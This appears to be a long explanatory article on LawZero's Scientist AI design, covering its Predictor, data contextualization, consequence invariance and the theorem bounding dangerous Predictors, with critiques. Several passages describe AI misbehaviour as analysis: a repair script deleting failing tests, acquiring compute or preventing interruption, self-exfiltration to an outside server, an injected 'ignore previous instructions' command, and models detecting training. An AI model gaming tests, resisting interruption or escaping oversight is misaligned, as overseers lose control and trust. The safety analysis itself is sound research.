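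According to the 2025 paper, a language model that has learned only to continue text, before any training as an assistant, is not goal-directed because it reproduces the whole range of human writing without preferring any of it. But the paper also warns that a model may infer that the person it is imitating has a goal, and produce text that pursues it. So although the model has no fixed goal of its own, each piece of text it produces may pursue one, and a program that runs the text as commands will act on that goal. Such a model is therefore less of an agent than a chatbot trained to please its users, but it is very easy to use as an agent.

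A route planner searches thousands of roads for the quickest way to an address. It plans, and it has a limited goal, which the driver supplied. But it can only display the result, its data cover only roads, and it recommends the same route whether or not the driver follows it. Connecting it to a self-driving car would create an agent. If its developers also adjusted it according to how quickly cars arrived, it might learn to manage traffic by sending some drivers on longer routes to keep a road clear for others, although its screen would look the same.

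### A Predictor in a loop

Suppose a company's software fails its tests, and a programmer writes a short script to repair it. The goal G is "the software passes all its tests". The script does the following:

1. It collects 1,000 candidate actions, such as edits to the software.
2. For each one, it asks the Predictor how probable G would be if someone carried out the action.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
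4. It adds the result to the context for the next round of questions and starts again, until G is true.

In symbols, the script chooses the action *a* with the largest value of

Q(G | context, do(*a*)),

where Q is the Predictor's answer and "do(*a*)" means that someone carries out the action. This matches the formal definition of a rational agent. If outcomes in which G is true have a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0, then the expected utility of an action is simply the probability of G. The Predictor supplies the beliefs, and the script supplies the preferences and the choice.

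The Predictor itself still gives the same answers to the same questions and keeps no memory between them. Bengio and colleagues count this lack of memory as a safeguard, because an agent normally needs to keep track of its goal and its situation. In the loop, however, the script keeps track of both and passes them back with every question.

The combined system also behaves as if it had a purpose. According to the 2026 paper, intention is hard to establish but leaves a statistical trace, because a purposeful system reliably reaches outcomes that aimless behaviour would almost never reach. Suppose the repair takes ten steps, and only one of the 1,000 actions is right at each step. Choosing at random would succeed with probability (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If the Predictor ranks the right action first 95% of the time, the script would succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after asking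 it 10,000 questions.

The loop can be unsafe even if the Predictor is honest. Suppose G is for a piece of software to pass all its tests. The Predictor would correctly give deleting the failing tests a very high probability of achieving G, and the script would delete them. This is reward hacking without dishonesty or a hidden goal. Over a longer task, the script might also acquire more computing power or prevent an interruption if doing so made G more probable. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking the system for plans could bring back such risks even if nobody had trained it with rewards.

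Picking the highest-rated of many options also magnifies errors. Suppose all 1,000 actions really have a 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates are off by independent random amounts, typically about five percentage points. The highest estimate would then be around 66%. Because the script always acts on the highest estimate, that estimate could be too high at every step even if the Predictor is accurate on average.

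The 2025 paper notes that someone could build a loop like this accidentally or deliberately. The abstract of the 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. The guarantees concern goals that might arise within the Predictor, whereas the goal in this example is in the script.

Replacing the script with a person makes a difference only if she uses her judgement, for example by noticing that the top-ranked action is to delete the tests and refusing to do it. If she always carries out the top-ranked action, the same actions are taken as with the script, only more slowly.

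### The dispute over tools

People discussed AI that only answers questions long before LawZero existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which would give people information and leave them to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disputed that this would solve the safety problem. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that tools come under pressure to become agents, and the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model in which advanced AI consists of many separate services. Critics of Scientist AI have again challenged most of the premises behind the case for tools.

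One premise is that a system can work out what to do without doing it. Route planners show this is possible, at least for narrow tasks. Bengio and colleagues concede that an oracle's answers still influence the people who read them, so one can regard even an oracle as acting indirectly. They think this influence would be dangerous if the oracle had goals about the world, so they put much effort into preventing such goals.

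Supporters of tools also assume that people can judge an answer before they act on it. This becomes less realistic as the answers get harder to understand. A commenter on the forum post gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it. A person who can't follow the code adds little protection. Another commenter thought that asking an oracle for a plan would still be much less worrying than putting it in a loop, but did not say why. One possible reason is that a truthful oracle does not select its answers for their effects, but asking it for the plan most likely to achieve a goal means asking it to do so, however it was trained.

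Unlike an oracle that writes code, the Predictor can't hide anything in the robot's program if somebody else wrote it and the Predictor only rated it. This advantage shrinks when the Predictor rates many versions and people use the one with the highest rating. A choice among 1,000 programs carries about 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and repeated choices can shape a program considerably.

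The case for non-agentic AI also assumes that tools would be useful enough for people to do without agents. The 2026 paper discusses the objection that AI systems that can't run experiments, gather information and adapt as they go will lose out to ones that can. A commenter added that if a non-agentic method needs much more computation to reach the same ability, and more computation makes unwanted agency more likely, the method might not reduce agency overall. Nobody in the discussion had measured either effect, and the commenter thought that settling the question might take experiments.

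Even if tools were useful enough, people would have to keep them from becoming agents. One critic of the 2025 paper argued that it is easy to build some kind of agent out of an oracle by accident, as soon as its answers have any consistent effect on the world, and that developers may find it hard to avoid doing so. This argument seems too strong for a researcher who asks a few questions and thinks about the answers, but it is more convincing for a company that has connected a Predictor to its software and removes one human check after another to save time.

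Dividing the work among many specialized systems would limit each system's intelligence rather than its affordances or goals. Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate narrow agents, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot, if each has limited abilities and can act only in its own field. However, they add that several narrow systems could collude. Scientist AI takes a different approach, because its Predictor is supposed to assess statements in every field.

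### Putting the agency in the code

LawZero accepts that useful systems will sometimes need to act. It proposes putting any agency in the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, or leaving it to people (Bengio et al., 2026). The code could search a database, run a calculation or choose between possible answers, but only by explicit criteria that people have audited. The Predictor would not change, and its developers would never select it based on the effects of its answers.

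Anyone who reads the programmer's script can find G and change it, limit the script to ten steps, or require a person's permission before each step. People can't reliably make such changes to a goal that exists only as a pattern in billions of numbers.

The 2026 paper adds conditions for using tools such as search engines. The scaffold may call a tool only to answer the current question more accurately, and the result may enter the Predictor only as information. If a learned component decides which tools to call, its developers should define success as better predictions, not as effects on the world. These conditions suit a system that looks things up, but they would exclude the repair script, whose purpose is to change the software. An agent of that kind would need other rules.

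Bengio and colleagues have not yet specified the requirements that every acceptable scaffold must meet. They leave that, and the safety of agents built on the Predictor, to future work. They also leave open whether the Predictor's safety properties would hold when several Predictors interact.

Auditing the code may also reveal less than it seems to. The script's goal and its rule for choosing are easy to read, but neither includes anything about deleting tests. That strategy comes from the list of candidates and the Predictor's knowledge of software, so an auditor would have to think of it herself or see it in a trial run. With a more capable Predictor and a longer list, a short, clear script could find more such strategies.

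The list itself can be a source of implicit agency. For difficult tasks, another AI model would probably propose the 1,000 actions. If that model had learned goals from its training, it could propose only actions that served them, and the script would choose the best of a biased selection. LawZero's overview of its design describes a neutral estimator that checks a generator's proposals. The estimator can reject a bad proposal, but it can't choose a good one that the generator never made.

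Finally, the answer depends on people using an audited scaffold. Someone with unrestricted access to the Predictor could, in an afternoon, write a version of the repair script with a much worse goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone might turn the system into an unguarded agent for military or commercial purposes. They proposed guardrails, tight security around the system, and laws as defences.

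## How the Scientist AI Predictor is meant to work

The 2025 proposal divided Scientist AI into two parts. A world model would form theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. According to *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), the two together would return several possible answers, each with its probability.

Bengio and colleagues dropped this division in the design they published in July 2026. A single trained component, the Predictor, gives probabilities for both theories and answers, and the Explainer suggests which theories to consider. Worden had noted that the 2025 paper did not define how much of the world the world model would cover, particularly whether it would include human society. The new design settles this because the Predictor accepts any true-or-false statement in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code.

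Developers would first prepare the text, then train the Predictor on it, and then put a scaffold of ordinary code between the Predictor and its users.

### From text to records

This preparation, called contextualization, rewrites raw text to keep "source S said X" separate from "X is true". Every record becomes either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act reports that somebody said or wrote something, along with who, where and when. Communication acts are the default, so most ordinary text would fall into that category. According to LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the design rests on two choices, and this separation is one of them.

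For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization would turn this into a record only that the society made the claim in 2025. Because that record is true even though the claim is false, a system can learn about the society from it without learning false physics. This also works for text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", and for moral judgements. People who disagree about whether an action is wrong can still agree about who called it wrong.

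The boundary is less clear for established science. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Neither is a single measurement or a theorem, and elsewhere the July paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts. The designers would have to decide which scientific statements count as facts. If they accepted a false one, no later evidence could count against it unless somebody corrected the record, because training treats a factual record as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect some errors of this kind, and propose checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

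### Counting claims as evidence

Suppose a company announces that its new training method makes AI models more honest. Before the announcement, the probability that the method works is 0.3. Companies like this one make such announcements with probability 0.8 when their methods work and 0.4 when they don't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.86.

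Odds of 0.86 to 1 are a probability of 0.86 ÷ 1.86, or about 0.46. The announcement is some evidence that the method works, but the method probably still doesn't.

If three equally reliable sources make the claim independently, the odds double three times:

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 2³ ≈ 3.43,

which is a probability of about 0.77. If two of the three are news sites that copied the company's press release, there are three texts but only one piece of evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.46.

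Often nobody knows whether a source copied another. Suppose the chance of copying starts at 50%, and sources that copy always repeat the claim. Three matching claims then raise the chance of copying to about 72%, because independent sources often disagree. The probability that the method works is then about 55%. Contextualization attaches the names and dates needed for this calculation, but does not do the calculation itself.

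A model trained to imitate text, by contrast, learns from the claim's three appearances that texts on this subject often repeat it. Even if the model somehow contained the information that the method fails, it should still give an announcement a 40% probability, because companies whose methods fail make one that often. That 40% would be correct about the text, but anyone who read it as the probability that the method works would be badly misled.

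Separating claims from facts need not lose anything that an ordinary language model learns. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could recover a language model from an accurate Predictor by asking it for the probability of each possible next word in a text. They have not tested whether training would produce a Predictor that accurate.

Because of this separation, an instruction hidden in text, such as a command on a web page for AI systems to ignore their previous instructions, also reaches the Predictor as a record that somebody wrote those words. The Predictor has no training in obeying them. An attacker might still corrupt the program that does the contextualizing, a problem Bengio and colleagues leave for future work.

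### Training towards the posterior

Training aims at the posterior, the probability of a statement after a starting belief, the prior, has taken in all the data. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, the target is

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the dataset of *n* contextualized records. Developers adjust the Predictor, Q, to bring Q(*y* | *x*) as close as they can to this number for every question.

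The prior assigns a probability to each causal model, which is a program that describes how each fact about the world depends on others. Shorter programs get higher prior probabilities. If every extra bit of length halves a model's prior probability, a model that is ten bits longer than another is about 1,000 times less probable before seeing any data. The data would have to be about 1,000 times more likely under the longer model for the two to become equally probable.

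Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, since that would mean weighing every such program against all the data. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior, but they don't give a full formula for one. The general idea is to remove inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities by penalizing them in training. For example, if the Predictor gives 60% to A, 50% to B if A is true, and 40% to both together, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3.

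Most of what people want to know will never appear in the data as a factual observation, so the Predictor needs another way to learn it. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim. It can add others, such as that the author had money at stake. The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the records.

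Developers can normally question a model only about the kinds of variable that appeared in its training examples, which don't include hidden causes. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio presented a way around this known problem: if the model expresses hidden causes in natural language, people can ask about them in the same words they use for everything else.

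This works only if "X is true" comes to mean that X is true. A variable that really meant "most well-informed people believe X" would explain much of the same text. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favor the intended meaning, because one fact can explain measurements, translations, contradictions and many unrelated people's claims, while a substitute needs extra complexity to fit them all. Their argument is more convincing where measurements can separate truth from opinion than in subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people have written. They present it as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, in many paraphrases, and checking that the answers differ where they should.

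The accuracy claims assume unlimited data and computation. More computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior for the data it has, and more data improves the posterior itself, as long as new records keep adding information about how the world works and the prior includes a correct causal model. With limited data and computation, the Predictor can be wrong because the posterior is wrong or because training never reached it.

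Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident mistakes, such as the Predictor assigning more than 95% probability to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%. They prove that such mistakes become vanishingly rare with enough computation, but they assume in the proof that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. They leave to future work how large the error would be with a given amount of computation.

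Worden doubts that testing can establish trust in any large neural network. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 multiplications right, he argues, nobody can conclude that it will get the next one right, because nobody has a simple theory of how it works. He therefore wants world models to consist of symbolic AI or conventional software. The Predictor is a neural network, so it would not meet this standard. The comparison goes too far, because tests on a random sample of questions give statistical evidence about similar questions. They give much less evidence about unfamiliar questions, and researchers are likely to ask many of those.

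### Direct and explained answers

The quickest way to get an answer is to pass the question through the network once. In LawZero's example, someone enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05. Bengio and colleagues compare this single pass to human intuition and expect it to be fast but sometimes inconsistent, especially on questions unlike those in training.

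A slower method uses the Explainer. It proposes intermediate statements, the Predictor scores them, and the system averages over the possibilities. For the company's training method, the Explainer might propose "the company tested the method on tasks that it had not used in training". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4. It gives the method a 0.7 chance of working if the statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. The answer is then

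0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

A longer explanation has too many possibilities to add up this way, since 30 true-or-false statements have more than a billion combinations. The system would instead repeatedly draw truth values at random, using the Predictor's probabilities, and average the answers that follow from each draw. It could do this for several explanations of the same question.

The Explainer chooses intermediate statements but does not determine whether any statement is true. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, this choice would not affect the final answer. In practice the probabilities won't be perfectly consistent, and a good explanation helps by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a proof sketch may allow more confidence than a direct guess. A badly chosen explanation could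 make the answer worse.

Users can see the intermediate statements as well as the final probability. If a researcher knows that the company never tested its method on new tasks, they can add this to the context and ask again, and the probability falls to 0.3.

### Releasing an answer

The scaffold controls whether users receive the Predictor's estimate. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if release would raise that probability too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number will cause harm, so the scaffold returns only a symbol that means "no prediction".

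Any document the scaffold fetches to improve an answer must be contextualized before the Predictor uses it. Otherwise, the Predictor could treat a claim on a web page as a fact.

### Consequence invariance

Although the scaffold takes the effects of answers into account, training must never favour a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. This requirement is called consequence invariance. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, and the objective neither rewards nor penalises the real or predicted effects of answers. Developers may choose among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) by how well they fit the fixed data, but not by what happens after release.

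This rules out choosing the checkpoint whose forecasts most often came true after release, because that checkpoint might be the one that was best at making its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose. Developers can still record what happened after a forecast and add it to the dataset for a later training run, where it is treated like any other evidence.

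The rule covers the objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoints. It is less clear whether it also covers redesigning the whole training method because a company's customers disliked the answers. Such a redesign would also favour Predictors for their effects, but more slowly.

Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version of the requirement as well. Take two futures that are equally probable given the past, and swap their labels everywhere. A training process without a preference between them should treat a Predictor and its relabelled twin alike. If σ is a relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, then

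ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that a training step turns the Predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ.

To show what such a symmetry prevents, they use the example of a counter that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the real probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to steer the counter to +5 without making an inaccurate forecast. Doing so would mean favouring steps to the right at −3, 0 and +3. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right cannot do this, because it must give a step to the right a 50% chance at 0, and if it gives 70% at +3, it must give 30% at −3.

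The protection has gaps. The same Predictor could steer the counter towards 0, because that goal stays the same when left and right are swapped. The mathematical requirement also applies to the training process, not to every Predictor produced during training, since a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour, and they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

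### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A Predictor trained under these rules can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers would train it on questions such as "how probable is *y* if the system publishes the answer *q*?" and mark the publication as an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside.

The distinction matters because an intervention is not evidence about the past. If an analyst who has studied a bank's accounts says that the bank will fail, her forecast is evidence that its loans are bad. If somebody forces her to say it, the forecast reveals nothing about the loans, but depositors may still panic. To predict the effects of forcing her, the Predictor must keep its estimate of the loans unchanged and work out what the depositors will do. It would rely on causal patterns from the past, assuming that the same causal laws will hold in the future.

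Training must not adjust the Predictor according to how its published answer changes these predicted effects. Without this rule, training could reduce errors by favouring answers that make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one option, splitting the training objective into two terms. One term fits the Predictor's account of the past to the dataset, and the other trains its forecasts while holding that account fixed. They have not shown that this satisfies the mathematical version of consequence invariance.

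A published forecast is accurate only if it is still right after people react to it. The scaffold therefore looks for a probability *q* that satisfies

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*)).

The bank might have a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic, and they might panic whenever the published probability is above 50%. Both 5% and 90% would then satisfy the equation. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, so the scaffold must choose by a written rule that people have audited, such as publishing the answer with less predicted harm. Under that rule it would publish 5%, and the bank would probably survive.

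Sometimes no forecast remains correct once it is published. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam, but if the published probability is above 50%, enough drivers avoid the road to cut the chance to 20%. Publishing 80% then makes the true chance 20%, while publishing 20% leaves it at 80%. In such cases, the scaffold can choose the forecast with the smallest remaining error. Here that is 50%, which is 30 percentage points too low.

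Consequence invariance keeps the choice between 5% and 90% out of the Predictor's training, but whoever writes the scaffold's rules still makes that choice, and it may determine whether a bank fails. Auditors would need to review those rules as policy as well as code.

### What LawZero has built

Most of this design has not been built. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but do not give a finished algorithm. Someone still has to build a program that can sort an enormous amount of text, recognise who is claiming what, and almost never mistake a claim for a fact. An existing language model could probably do much of this work, but its mistakes would enter the Predictor's training data.

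In late November 2026, LawZero's list of research included no trained Predictor, prototype or benchmark. It did include an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes switch off signals this way during training, so the result suggests that a model might be able to detect that it is in training. That is relevant to whether developers can trust the behaviour they see during training, but the experiment did not test any part of the Scientist AI pipeline.

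LawZero has raised money for the remaining work. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. When Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said they would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. This implies that most of that training was still to come. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, will partner with LawZero on the Canadian computing facility that the government money will pay for.

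Some useful experiments could start before that facility is ready. The suggested tests of whether a model separates facts from claims would probably be informative even on a small model, and researchers could compare a contextualization program's output with text sorted by hand.

It is also unclear what LawZero will train first. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that, at the 2025 launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method using open-source AI models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the largest scale. A LawZero vice-president told Patriquin in July 2026 that she hoped to build the method into the models of companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. But the July paper says the Predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, because its safety argument depends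 on training only on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues accept that retraining an existing model could provide evidence of how well their method works.

If LawZero builds its planned guardrail on an existing language model, the 2027 demonstration could show whether the method improves calibration, but the July paper's safety argument, as written, would not apply to the product.

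## The argument that the Predictor would not develop goals of its own

After training, the Predictor would still only approximate the posterior, and its errors could happen to serve a goal. For example, a Predictor that understated only the risks of giving it more computing power would make people more likely to give it more.

Bengio thinks honest training makes it very unlikely that the Predictor would develop goals of its own. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety," he told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The July 2026 paper supports this with two results. The first shows that with unlimited computation, as the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, the whole system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior itself. But every real training run stops before that point, and Bengio and colleagues worry that a run could pass through dangerous Predictors on the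 way, so their second result is a theorem that covers every step of training.

### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor by what would happen if people used it, and the theorem doesn't mention goals. The designers choose a harmful event, H, and describe it in ordinary language. H could be an AI system escaping human oversight, or one actor gaining more than a set amount of money, computing power or political influence. The Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the probability of H by too much, compared with withholding every answer.

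The comparison uses odds. Suppose H has a probability of 1% if the scaffold withholds everything and 2% if it releases answers. The odds rise from 1/99 to 2/98, a factor of about 2.02, whose natural logarithm is about 0.70. If the designers had set their limit, A_safe, at 0.5, this Predictor would be dangerous.

A commenter on the forum post by Bengio and colleagues objected to the 2025 paper on the grounds that almost any system looks non-agentic from some perspective, since even a language model "merely" predicts the next piece of text. This definition avoids that objection because the amount of harm a system causes does not depend on how anyone describes it.

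However, the definition compares probabilities from the Predictor's posterior, not real-world probabilities, so a Predictor could count as safe and still cause harm that nothing in its data pointed to. The definition also treats not answering as the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question about toxins, but a system that advises doctors during an emergency could do harm by not answering. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

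Small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail releases any answer that raises the odds of H by less than 1%. If 1,000 answers each raise the odds by almost that much, and the increases compound, the odds grow by a factor of about 20,000. A one-in-a-billion risk becomes roughly one in 50,000, even though the guardrail worked as intended every time. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that even a perfectly honest Predictor would stay within A_safe over its whole period of use. Otherwise, more training would lead towards a dangerous Predictor.

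### The premises

The argument for the theorem begins with the claim that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health support chatbot that uses the Predictor as its guardrail. Suppose H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy when they started. The chatbot would probably have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to pass about 100 harmful replies per user as safe. The total would be about 10,000 false "safe" judgments, spread over many different conversations.

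Predictors that make all of those errors should be rare, even among Predictors that are equally inaccurate overall. The training loss measures this inaccuracy and grows as the answers move away from the posterior. Two Predictors with the same loss can be wrong about entirely different things. One may be wrong about rainfall and medieval history, for example. Only a few would be wrong about exactly the 10,000 replies that matter and err toward "safe" every time.

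The remaining premise is that training would not steer towards these few. Consequence invariance means nothing in the objective rewards progress towards H. Bengio and colleagues compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if there is some sign that the search is getting closer.

### The theorem and its proof

All possible Predictors can be divided into narrow bands, each containing Predictors with almost the same loss. Training starts from random numbers and processes the data in random order, so each step *t* has a probability distribution over Predictors, νₜ, where ν₀ is the distribution before training. The set of dangerous Predictors is *D*.

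R_shell measures how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. It is their largest share in any band:

R_shell = the largest value of ν₀(*D* | *B*) over all bands *B*.

C_bad measures how much training can increase that share. It is a number large enough that, at every step and in every band,

νₜ(*D* | *B*) ≤ C_bad × ν₀(*D* | *B*).

Theorem 5.26 of the paper states that the probability of having a dangerous Predictor at any given step is at most the product of the two:

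νₜ(*D*) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes three lines. The overall probability is the average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each one:

νₜ(*D*) = Σ νₜ(*D* | *B*) × νₜ(*B*)

≤ Σ C_bad × ν₀(*D* | *B*) × νₜ(*B*)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ νₜ(*B*) = C_bad × R_shell.

The second line uses the definition of C_bad and the third uses the definition of R_shell. The last sum is 1 because every Predictor is in exactly one band. (The paper also assumes that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that had no chance at all of appearing at the start.)

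Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10⁻⁹. If training can make dangerous Predictors up to 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most 10⁻⁹ × 10³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the theorem's bound is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ = 1, which gives no assurance because every probability is at most 1.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, and that the theorem is only algebra once one grants the limit on C_bad. In its press release, LawZero describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, which include both factors being small. It adds that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

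The designers' choice of A_safe affects the result too. A stricter limit means that a Predictor outside *D* is safer, but it also puts more Predictors into *D*, so R_shell may rise. The theorem doesn't determine where the limit should be.

### Whether harm takes many errors

The chatbot example fits the first premise well, because gradually influencing 100 people takes many steps, but other harms may not require many. One of the paper's examples of escaping oversight is a system that copies its own parameters to an outside server. If an agent had already made harmless-looking preparations, a single approved command could be enough to do this.

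Alignment research can also depend on a single answer. Suppose a company asks whether a new method reliably prevents deception in its models, and the Predictor falsely answers that it almost certainly does. If the company then uses the method to train its most powerful model and releases it, that answer would be the main cause of any resulting harm.

Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this. They apply the argument to harms that require either many errors or very large ones, and a confident false answer about the company's method might count as a very large error. However, they think dangerous Predictors are rare mainly because many errors must coincide. That reason doesn't apply to a single large error, which a network can easily make on an unfamiliar question.

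### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

For the chatbot, Bengio and colleagues offer a rough calculation. Suppose 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any particular one of the 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

(10⁻²)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

They call the 1% illustrative and warn that the theorem does not assume independence. The warning matters because errors in neural networks often share a cause. If a Predictor has not learned to recognise slow manipulation, it may pass all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in 10,000 has that blind spot, the dangerous share is 10⁻⁴, not the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ that independence would imply.

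An appendix to the paper offers a more careful argument based on geometry. It bounds the dangerous share of a band after training by

exp(K + M + log N − *d*Ψ),

where *d* is roughly the number of questions the Predictor could answer, and *d*Ψ measures how rare the harmful error patterns are in a space of that size. The other terms are corrections (M stands here for a longer symbol in the paper). N is the number of different error patterns that would bring about H, M allows for an uneven starting distribution, and K allows for training that happens to lean towards dangerous Predictors.

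In the simplest version, each Predictor in a band is a point on a sphere with *d* dimensions, and its coordinates show how its error is divided among the questions. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 matter for H. If the points are spread evenly, those 10,000 questions account for 1% of the squared error on average. Suppose also that a Predictor is dangerous only if they account for at least half of its squared error. By the paper's formula, *d*Ψ is about 807,000, so before corrections the share of Predictors in the band that are dangerous is at most e^(−807,000).

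Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to grow roughly in line with the number of errors that must coincide. If each equals 10,000 and M is zero, the exponent changes from −807,000 to −787,000, and the bound is still tiny. But if a Predictor needs only 2% of its squared error to fall on the harmful questions, twice the average, then *d*Ψ is about 2,000, while the corrections add up to 20,000. The bound is then far above 1 and gives no assurance.

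Even with a huge number of possible questions, a Predictor is dangerous only if its errors have a very unusual distribution, and nobody has estimated how unusual that distribution must be for a realistic harm. Bengio and colleagues add that such distributions need not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss, where many different Predictors are almost equally accurate.

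### Whether random networks are the right comparison

R_shell describes untrained networks, whose weights are random and whose answers are close to guesses. But the Predictors that people would use are in the low-loss bands, which random networks almost never reach. Even if reaching such a band took only 1,000 correct yes-or-no answers, and a random network had a 50% chance of getting each one right, its chance of reaching the band would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

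The share of those extraordinarily lucky networks that is dangerous has a mathematical definition, but nobody could ever collect a sample of them to measure it, and they may work quite differently from trained ones. A random network that passed an arithmetic test by luck might contain a jumble of unrelated rules, while a trained network might have learned to add. If training tends to produce mechanisms that are very rare among lucky random networks, some of those mechanisms could be dangerous, in which case C_bad would be enormous.

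Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem with the correction M, which compares the real starting distribution with a neutral one. They note that developers can choose a cautious starting point. For example, an untrained Predictor that gives every harm a probability near 50% is far from making false "safe" judgments. This helps less in the low-loss bands, because most ordinary answers are harmless and an accurate Predictor must have learned to give most harms a very low probability. Little of the original caution would be left.

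### Whether an internal optimiser could arise

An internal optimiser is a part of a trained network that searches for ways to reach some goal, which need not be one that developers rewarded. If planning helped a network to predict, for instance, training might produce a general planner because it reduced the loss, and the planner might then pursue something other than accurate prediction.

The online essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives an argument for expecting a predictor to become a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their results. In one reader's summary, the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general in a way that collections of simple rules are not. Another reader objected that the essay starts by assuming an advanced agent trapped in a box, whereas in practice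 developers fit a model to past observations and then extend it to future ones.

The objection correctly describes how developers train predictors, but it doesn't show what the trained model contains. A network that predicts chess players well probably has to represent good moves and may have to search for them, but this doesn't imply that the search controls the network's answers about anything else. The essay's argument also has to show that the network would go from using search as a tool for prediction to choosing all its outputs for their effects, and generality alone doesn't show that.

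Bengio and colleagues reply that H requires a structured pattern of false "safe" judgments, whether the dangerous errors come from an internal optimiser or from an ordinary failure to fit the data, and that such patterns are rare in every band. They do not claim that internal optimisers are impossible.

This reply seems too quick. The pattern is rare if errors are scattered by chance, but an internal optimiser would produce all of the errors from one mechanism, so what matters is how often training produces that mechanism. The theorem covers this case, because such an optimiser would make C_bad large, but the rarity of the pattern gives no reason to think that C_bad is small. Bengio and colleagues think it is small because training could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link with something it does reward, such as capability or coherence. People who worry about internal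 optimisers think that such a link exists.

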